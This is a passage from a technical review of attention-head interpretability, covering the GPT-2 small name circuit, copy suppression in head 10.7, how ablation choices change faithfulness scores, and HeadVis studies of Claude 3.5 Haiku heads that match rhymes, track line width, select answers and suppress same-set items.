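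*Minimality* holds if each head makes a difference when it is removed after some other set of heads. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, though 9.0 and 11.9 barely reached that level. The test ignores the direction of the change, so name mover 9.6 counts as worth including even though removing it after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

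The circuit analysis also assumes that the MLPs are intact. Knocking out all of them except the first changed the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model preferred the wrong name.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

On prompts about Mary and John, head 10.7 looks like a specialist in names. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, and found a more general function. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should end with "war":

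1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, here "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it, though not enough to change the answer. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' contribution to head 10.7's input, its attention to the two names differed by only 0.08. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, and they account for 39% of the compensation that Wang and colleagues observed. Backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to names when the name movers stop copying them. Copy suppression also occurs in models trained without dropout, so at least this form of compensation doesn't require dropout.

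The weights support both halves of the account. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the researchers represented a token in the text by the output of the first MLP, MLP₀(W_E). The two tables for the head are then

OV: W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)  QK: W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

In the OV table, 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary were among the ten whose logits fell most when they were attended to. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when a token received more than a tenth of the attention, it was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

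The QK table uses the unembedding vector of a predicted token as the query. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the same token in the text. The match was much weaker when MLP₀(W_E) was used as both query and key, so the head attends to copies of a predicted token rather than copies of the current one.

### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head's direct effect on the logits except copy suppression. They kept the contribution of a source token only if it was among the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was already predicting most strongly. From that contribution, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, using KL divergence, and compared this with replacing the head's whole direct effect by its average:

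share explained = 1 − D_copy suppression only / D_average

The result was 76.9% across ordinary text and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most. Restricting only the source tokens gave 95.2%, and restricting only the outputs gave 81.1%.

The figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression explained only 45% of the head's effect when measured by the absolute change in loss. The restrictions on sources and outputs, applied separately, also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so neither is a very demanding test. When the researchers computed the head's attention to each token using only the predicted token's direction in the query, they recovered just 25% of its effect, or 61% after including related words and fitting a correction for each token. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing say the project's main limitation is their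 poor understanding of the query, which the head uses to find the tokens it attends to.

### Where it attends with nothing to suppress

One would expect head 10.7 to rest on the first token when the model isn't predicting a repeated word. McDougall and colleagues did not measure this, but some of their results fit it. The 5% of predictions that the head affected most accounted for half of its benefit to the model. In these cases, excluding the start token, the two tokens the head attended to most received an average of only 0.21 of its attention each. That leaves more than half for the start token and all others, even where the head was most useful.

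The start token in such experiments is GPT-2's end-of-text marker, which is among the tokens that head 10.7 suppresses least. This is consistent with the head resting on the start token, but it shows only that the head doesn't lower the marker's own logit. We would have to measure the length of the vector the head writes from the start token to know whether it writes almost nothing. The median head in GPT-2 medium writes a very short vector from that token, but head 10.7 in GPT-2 small may differ.

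The forum post *The Self-Hating Attention Head* describes the same kind of default in another GPT-2 head. This head attends from a word to other words in the same category, such as from "red" to "blue", and to the start token if there are none.

### Three ways to remove a head that mostly rests

If head 10.7 rests on most text, it matters a lot what replaces its output. Suppose a head works at one position in ten, and its output in some direction is 5 when it works and 0.2 when it rests. Its average output is then 0.68. The table shows how each replacement changes the output.

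| Replacement | At a resting position | At a working position | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.2 | −5 | 2.54 |
| Average | +0.48 | −4.32 | 2.07 |
| Output from a random position | 0 (nine times in ten) or +4.8 | −4.8 (nine times in ten) or 0 | 4.15 |

Zeroing the head's output hardly affects the resting positions, unless later layers depend on the small constant of 0.2. Replacing the output with its average makes the head write a little everywhere, even where it would normally rest. Swapping in another of the head's outputs usually does nothing at a resting position, but one time in ten it inserts a full working output. In this example, half of the squared change from swapping comes from positions where the head was resting. A researcher could mistake the resulting damage for evidence that the head does something useful there.

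The source of the average or swapped output matters too. An average over web pages would come mostly from positions where the head is resting, but head 10.7 may nearly always be active at the end of a sentence about people. Wang and colleagues average over their own templates, which preserves whatever the head does in all of them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these interventions on a common scale. They compare two prompts on which a component has activations a and a′, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2. Setting the activation to v corresponds to a dose of

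λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The original activation has λ = 1, the midpoint has λ = 0, and a full swap has λ = −1. If a component's activation is 5 on the original prompt and 1 on the other, zeroing it gives λ = −1.5, which overshoots the swap. If the component rests on the other prompt, with an activation of 0, zeroing and swapping have the same effect.

Ahmad and colleagues use this scale to argue that compensation doesn't begin when a component fails. They found that a later component's contribution often changes linearly with the dose. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed this pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. By this account, removing the signal releases an opposition that was already there, as it does with head 10.7. The other three heads did not fit the pattern, and they claim linearity only for doses between −1 and 1, so it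 need not hold for every case of zeroing.

### How the choice changes the circuit's score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reran the faithfulness test with several such choices. The original 87% came from averaging the outputs of whole heads, with each head active only at specified token positions. They found that:

- Replacing only the connections outside the circuit, rather than whole heads, raised the score substantially. With specified positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.
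- Swapping in outputs from prompts with unrelated names gave lower scores than averaging. For whole heads, the difference was statistically significant.
- Ignoring token positions, so that each head was either in the circuit everywhere or nowhere, lowered the score.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher score than dividing the average logit differences.

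Individual prompts also varied widely, so the circuit can match the model on average but not on many particular sentences.

Miller and colleagues show why zeroing matters in a tiny transformer built to perform a known algorithm, though they did not test it on the GPT-2 small circuit. One connection carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Swapping leaves it intact, so the connection appears unnecessary, while zeroing destroys it and makes the connection appear essential. They conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Zeroing tests for everything the model needs to produce a name at all, whereas averaging tests how it chooses between names. The constant that a resting head may write raises the same problem, because zeroing removes it and averaging mostly keeps it.

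### Beyond one sentence template

A circuit found on one kind of sentence may not describe what its heads do on other text, or even how the model solves the same task when the sentences change slightly. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests prompts that add "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names then appear twice, so the simple algorithm would discard both. The paper also tests a version in which "Mary" appears three times.

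| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit's success on the new prompts is an artifact of averaging. The test replaces information with averages at every position except the second "John", so only that token can send information to the duplicate-token heads. The circuit therefore always treats "John" as the repeated name. In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the later "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends much more to "John".

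Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. Allowing the repeated "Mary" to reach the duplicate-token heads brought the ratios to 0.77 and 0.78. The same heads therefore account for most of the model's behavior on these sentences, but the simple algorithm doesn't fully describe what they compute.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that adding a second "Mary" would cause errors. When they added one, the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of their prompts. When they added a third "John" instead, it did so in 0.4%.

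A narrow dataset can lead to a misleading label even when the circuit is right, as with head 10.7. "Negative name mover" describes what the head does in these sentences, but the head suppresses repeated predictions of many kinds. It also has the strongest anti-induction behavior of any head in the model, lowering the logit of a token that an induction head would copy. McDougall and colleagues explain this as copy suppression too, because induction heads first predict the repeated token and head 10.7 then suppresses it.

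More recent work supports the importance of the S-inhibition heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) searched for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the task by its own measure. In GPT-2 small, no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but three of the four S-inhibition heads together passed the threshold of 0.9. These heads can't produce a name alone, so the search probably found where the model selects between the names rather than a complete circuit. At a stricter threshold of 0.95, the original model needed four heads, while five other GPT-2 small models trained with different random seeds needed only two or three.

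Larger models seem to spread the decision more widely. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) removed a small set of directions from the residual stream at the second occurrence of the subject's name. This reduced GPT-2 small's score for distinguishing the names to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. In five other models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, the score was still 0.76 to 0.88, and it fell to 0.55 or less only when the researchers also removed directions at the final position.

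In the published version of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) report that Llama 2 has heads that suppress copying on ordinary text, but with weaker effects than head 10.7. On the name task, they found no clear division between heads that make the correct name more likely and heads that make it less likely. Copy suppression therefore carries over to Llama 2 better than the name-task circuit that led researchers to it.

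## Reading the attention heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Elhage and colleagues used two tables of tokens to describe a head in a one-layer model. In a deep model, the vector at each position holds much more than the identity of its token, so such tables miss most of what a head reads. Researchers at Anthropic have extended the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model built for general use rather than for research, by using features in place of tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines four of the model's heads in detail.

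### Features in place of tokens

A feature is a direction in the residual stream with a readable meaning, such as "this is the correct answer". As Chris Olah recalls in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), he and his coauthors had no way to extract features when they wrote the 2021 framework. Researchers now find them with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild residual-stream vectors from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few directions at a time:

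x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + b + e

Here d_a is the direction of feature a, and f_a is its activation, which is zero for most features at any given position. The term b is the same for every input, and e is the remaining error. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

Luger and colleagues' HeadVis tool uses a dictionary of 10 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dictionary to study how the model breaks lines.

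### QK and OV attribution

Because an attention score is bilinear, a researcher can insert the feature sums on both sides and multiply them out. If f_a are the activations at the query position i and g_b those at the key position j, the score is

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (d_aᵀ W_QK d_b) + terms with the constants and errors

Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the terms add up exactly to the score.

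One example is a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the relevant heads, a "Mary" feature on the query side interacts with a "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side. Independently, a feature for the names of aunts and uncles interacts with itself. The numbers below are made up. The last factor in each product is the weight d_aᵀ W_QK d_b.

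| | Key: "token after 'Mary'" (activation 2) | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" (activation 3) | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 3 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Query: "name of an aunt or uncle" (activation 2) | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 |

If the constants and errors add 1, the score is 10. The head combines two separate matches. If it matched only one property, the rows of the table would be multiples of each other, and the zeros rule this out. Kamath and colleagues also found that the query-side constant interacts with general name features, so these heads attend more to names whatever the current token is. GPT-2's query biases raise attention to the first position in a similar way.

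The attention on "Sue" still depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose the first token scores 6 and nine other tokens score 0, as in this report's first worked example. "Sue" then gets 0.98 of the attention. Removing the aunt feature from the query lowers the score for "Sue" to 7 and its attention to 0.73, while removing the "Mary" feature lowers the score to 4 and the attention to 0.12. Losing a feature pair starts to matter when the score for "Sue" gets close to the resting token's score, which QK attribution for "Sue" alone doesn't include.

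OV attribution treats the output in the same way. The head at position i receives A_ij g_b W_OV d_b from feature b at position j. Its contribution to an output feature c is

A_ij g_b (d_cᵀ W_OV d_b)

Kamath and colleagues multiply this by the output feature's activation as well and use the result to find the heads that carry information between two features. In a deep model, information can also pass through chains of heads, and there are far too many chains to trace one by one. The researchers avoid this problem by training an autoencoder for every layer, so that each step crosses a single layer, but the steps through MLPs are then no longer linear.

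To test an attribution, the researchers used a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". They removed the feature for the names of aunts and uncles from "Sally", but only in the keys of selected heads. Once they had changed roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, so other heads had been compensating, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2.

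### How HeadVis leaves out resting positions

A researcher using HeadVis usually starts with a plot of all heads, picks one with an extreme value on some measure, reads examples of its attention, and then runs attributions on individual pairs of tokens. If the examples were mostly positions where the head rests on a default token, the researcher would learn little from them about what the head does.

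For each head, the tool plots the queries, keys and outputs of selected token pairs using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. It selects the pairs whose output vector, A_ij W_OV x_j, is longest, the same measure that Kobayashi and colleagues used in BERT. This leaves out resting positions, where the output is very short.

The texts that a researcher reads come from a different ranking, based on the largest attention weight in each text. By that measure alone, a text where the head is resting could rank as high as one where it is working. According to the documentation for *headvis*, Anthropic's published code, the maximum should exclude the first position as both a source and a target of attention. This removes resting on the first token but not on a later line break or comma, so some of the highest-ranked texts could still show a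 head at rest.

### An induction head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues began with induction heads, which HeadVis finds using a version of the prefix-matching score that uses ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. High-scoring heads in early layers often copy literally. Those in the middle layers also match things that are only similar, such as a word and its translation, two antonyms, "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

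One of these heads works on poetry. In an example, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. QK attribution pairs two features:

- On the query side, an "ea" sound at the end of a line.
- On the key side, a line break after an "ee" sound.

The OV circuit works as it would in any induction head, reading a feature for a line break and writing a feature that makes the model predict one. All of the flexibility is in the QK circuit, which compares sounds instead of tokens.

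The induction score misses such matches because it counts only identical tokens. The researchers noticed the head because it also performs ordinary induction. A head that matched only rhymes would score close to zero, and a count of induction heads based on repeated random tokens would miss it too.

### A line-width head with three jobs

The second head comes from Gurnee and colleagues' work on text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, the model has to compute the number of characters in the current line, the line width, and whether the next word will fit. It receives only tokens, so it must learn to count characters.

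In the first layer, several heads estimate the number of characters in the current line by using the previous line break as an attention sink. Each head attends only to the line break for the first s tokens, then spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens. A token has about four characters on average, so the head writes an estimate of about 4s characters while it attends to the line break, and 4(s + r) once its attention has moved away completely. With s = 5 and r = 10, these estimates are 20 and 60. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Together, five such heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The line break is a sink here but not a resting token, because the head writes useful information when it attends there.

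Other heads compare the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found them through QK attribution. The strongest pair was a query feature for a count of 35 to 50 characters and a key feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and for a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's query and key weights rotate these vectors so that their similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends to the line break just before the line is full. One such head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the model combines several heads that respond at different distances.

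The line-width head helps supply the width by attending from each line break to the previous one. When Luger and colleagues looked at it in HeadVis, they found that it also attends within words and years that the tokenizer has split:

| Behavior | Example | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | Two successive line breaks | From the later one to the earlier one |
| Split words | "interpret" + "ability" | From "ability" to "interpret" |
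| Split years | "1" + "776" | From "776" to "1" |

The three behaviors form separate clusters in the PCA plots of the queries, keys and outputs, and they account for most of the examples that the researchers read. Such a head is called polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated functions. The task on which researchers first found the head showed only part of what it does, as was the case with head 10.7 in GPT-2 small.

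A head can perform several functions more easily than a single MLP neuron can, because it can write the output of each function in a different direction. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. Luger and colleagues have not established whether this head works alone or shares its functions with others. They suggest, but did not carry out, a stricter test, which is to find weights for three separate heads that each perform one function and together reproduce the original.

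The year example also shows a limit of QK attribution. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999, and on individual examples the attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow. When the researchers inserted each of these years into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Nothing in the individual examples or their attributions had suggested this cutoff. An attribution breaks down one score that the model has already computed, so it can't show where a pattern stops.

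An earlier experiment by Gurnee and colleagues had also shown these heads responding to unexpected text. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly related to code.

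### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues found the third head with a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. To answer, the model has to attend to "1945" rather than the two wrong years. QK attribution showed that a "correct answer" feature on the key side interacts with a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. It also interacts with the constant on the query side, so such heads favor correct answers to some extent in any context. When the researchers reduced the "correct answer" feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, the model's answer changed. They could not trace how the model recognizes the correct answer, because errors in the feature dictionary obscured that step.

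None of the examples with the highest attention in HeadVis were multiple-choice questions, which are rare in ordinary text. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of the head's function, and the PCA plots showed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues therefore ran attributions on other examples, including a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key side had a feature marking some content as relevant, the query side had a feature indicating that the model was about to produce that content, and the OV circuit copied it.

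The features differed from one example to the next, so the head could be performing many similar tasks or a single general one. To find out, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights, W_K, and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other contexts. These features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but W_K maps them to nearly the same key. The query weights, W_Q, do the same for the query features. With the line-width head, by contrast, the features most strongly linked to a year were all about years.

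This is good evidence for a shared function, and Luger and colleagues think the head probably has only one. However, they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on new text. They also did not test one consequence of a shared key. If a text contained both a correct answer and a passage marked as relevant for another reason, a multiple-choice query should draw the head to both.

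### Countries and the city that does not belong

The fourth head attends mostly between places, people and teams, but not between the pairs one would expect. It attends from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets" to him, although he is better known for playing for the Nets. It attends from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

Luger and colleagues tested this on 185 sentences that say five listed cities are all in a certain country, when one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The test compares only the cities with each other, so a large share of the attention may have gone to other tokens.

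The weights explain the preference. After subtracting averages, the researchers compared each country's query with the keys of many cities:

| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |

The head reverses the sign of an existing similarity. It lowers the scores of all the other cities rather than matching the country with the foreign city, and the softmax then gives more weight to the foreign city. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. Same-set suppression affects where the head attends, whereas copy suppression in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of a predicted token.

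Kamath and colleagues had found a similar reversal in heads that help the model determine whether a statement is true. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the color fits, and others when it doesn't. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive in the first kind of head and mostly negative in the second, so the test that Elhage and colleagues devised for small models also works here. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer to whether a banana is yellow from yes to no.

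On ordinary text, same-set suppression is harder to recognize. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "a real laugh". In the QK attribution, the strongest pair is an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and a Zambian feature at "a". To test this, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with its capital, Lusaka. Across 51 other African countries, the median attention to "a" was 0.27.

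The word "a" is unrelated to Zambia, so the Zambian features at its position had to come from elsewhere. The researchers ranked all heads by their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit and the only earlier word connected with the country. One head attended to "chikumbuso", and its OV circuit wrote the Zambian features at "a" that the later head reads. This is K-composition, as between a previous-token head and an induction head, and the later head's attention pattern alone does not show it.

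The swap test supports suppression of the matching country, since both Zambian names had the lowest values reported. Suppression doesn't explain as well why "Ivory Coast" received so much more attention than most other foreign countries. Many of the head's examples also don't fit the pattern, because some aren't about places and others involve only places from the same region. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of the head's behavior. They describe only where the head attends, not what it writes.

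### From examples to rules

Luger and colleagues chose the four heads because each illustrated something, so the heads are not a representative sample. They report that attention patterns are typically harder to read in the middle layers than in early layers. Two of their three middle-layer heads still have no complete description.

A written rule could be tested on every example, by a person or another model. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) aims to produce such rules automatically. They would be more useful if they covered competition between tokens. A head may attend to A if A is present and to B otherwise, because A has the higher score. Resting is the simplest case, where B is the first token. Luger and colleagues note that their attributions can't reveal this competition, since they look at one pair of tokens at a time. *What Does a Sparse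 Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) partly addresses the problem by calculating scores between features from the weights and then applying a softmax across all possible keys. But in a real text only some of those features are present, and they also compete with the resting token.

A head may also be the wrong unit to describe. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, replaced an attention layer with a multitoken transcoder, which learns features that move from one position to another. For feature f, it computes an activation a_f at each source position, moves it using a mixture of the layer's own attention patterns, and writes a direction u_f at the destination:

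y_i = Σ_f u_f Σ_j (Σ_h c_fh A^h_ij) a_f(x_j)

The number c_fh determines how much feature f uses head h. Many of the 100,000 such features in an 18-layer model had readable attention patterns. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. When the researchers allowed each feature only one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Jermyn and colleagues took this as significant evidence that models spread some features across several heads. Luger and colleagues still regard this claim as unconfirmed, because nobody has worked out a specific example in a real language model.

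Multitoken transcoders reuse the original attention patterns and therefore can't explain them. Jermyn and colleagues tried to break the patterns down into pairs of one query direction and one key direction. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the method's success, and adding more hardly helped. They suspect that many heads need several directions at once, which would also explain why the answer-selection head is so hard to summarize. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, instead learn new QK circuits and report cleaner versions of induction heads and attention sinks. But like the transcoders, their method lets each feature write in only one direction, so it splits an induction head that can copy thousands of different tokens into many small features, even if the head is better understood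 as one.

### Newer and open models

Others have since applied these tools to newer models with public weights. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on the website Neuronpedia. Its example is an induction head in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, that helps repeat the Latin name of a beetle. The site also shows which pairs of query and key features explain attention in Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). These pages make it easier to find candidate heads, but someone still has to test what each head does.

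Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, measure how much of a score known features leave unexplained. Their method needs no feature dictionary. It compares the average product of queries and keys when a chosen property matches with the average when it doesn't:

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

Singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the query and key directions that carry the property. The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, using prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes and require the model to say where one is. Some heads find the box by both the object's name and its place in the order. Order takes up two or three dimensions, and the name takes up nine or ten. Swapping both between two boxes moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while swapping only one moved less.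 The method left part of the score unexplained, and it finds only properties that a researcher already knows to look for.

The character-counting mechanism carries over only partly to other models and tasks. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for it in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-4B on tasks such as tracking bracket depth and indentation. They found similar curved representations where a model can compute the quantity from the identity of nearby tokens, but not where it has to combine information across positions or work out meaning. The rotation by attention heads was also much stronger in Qwen3-4B than in Gemma 2, so a mechanism found in one model may be only a starting point for analyzing another.
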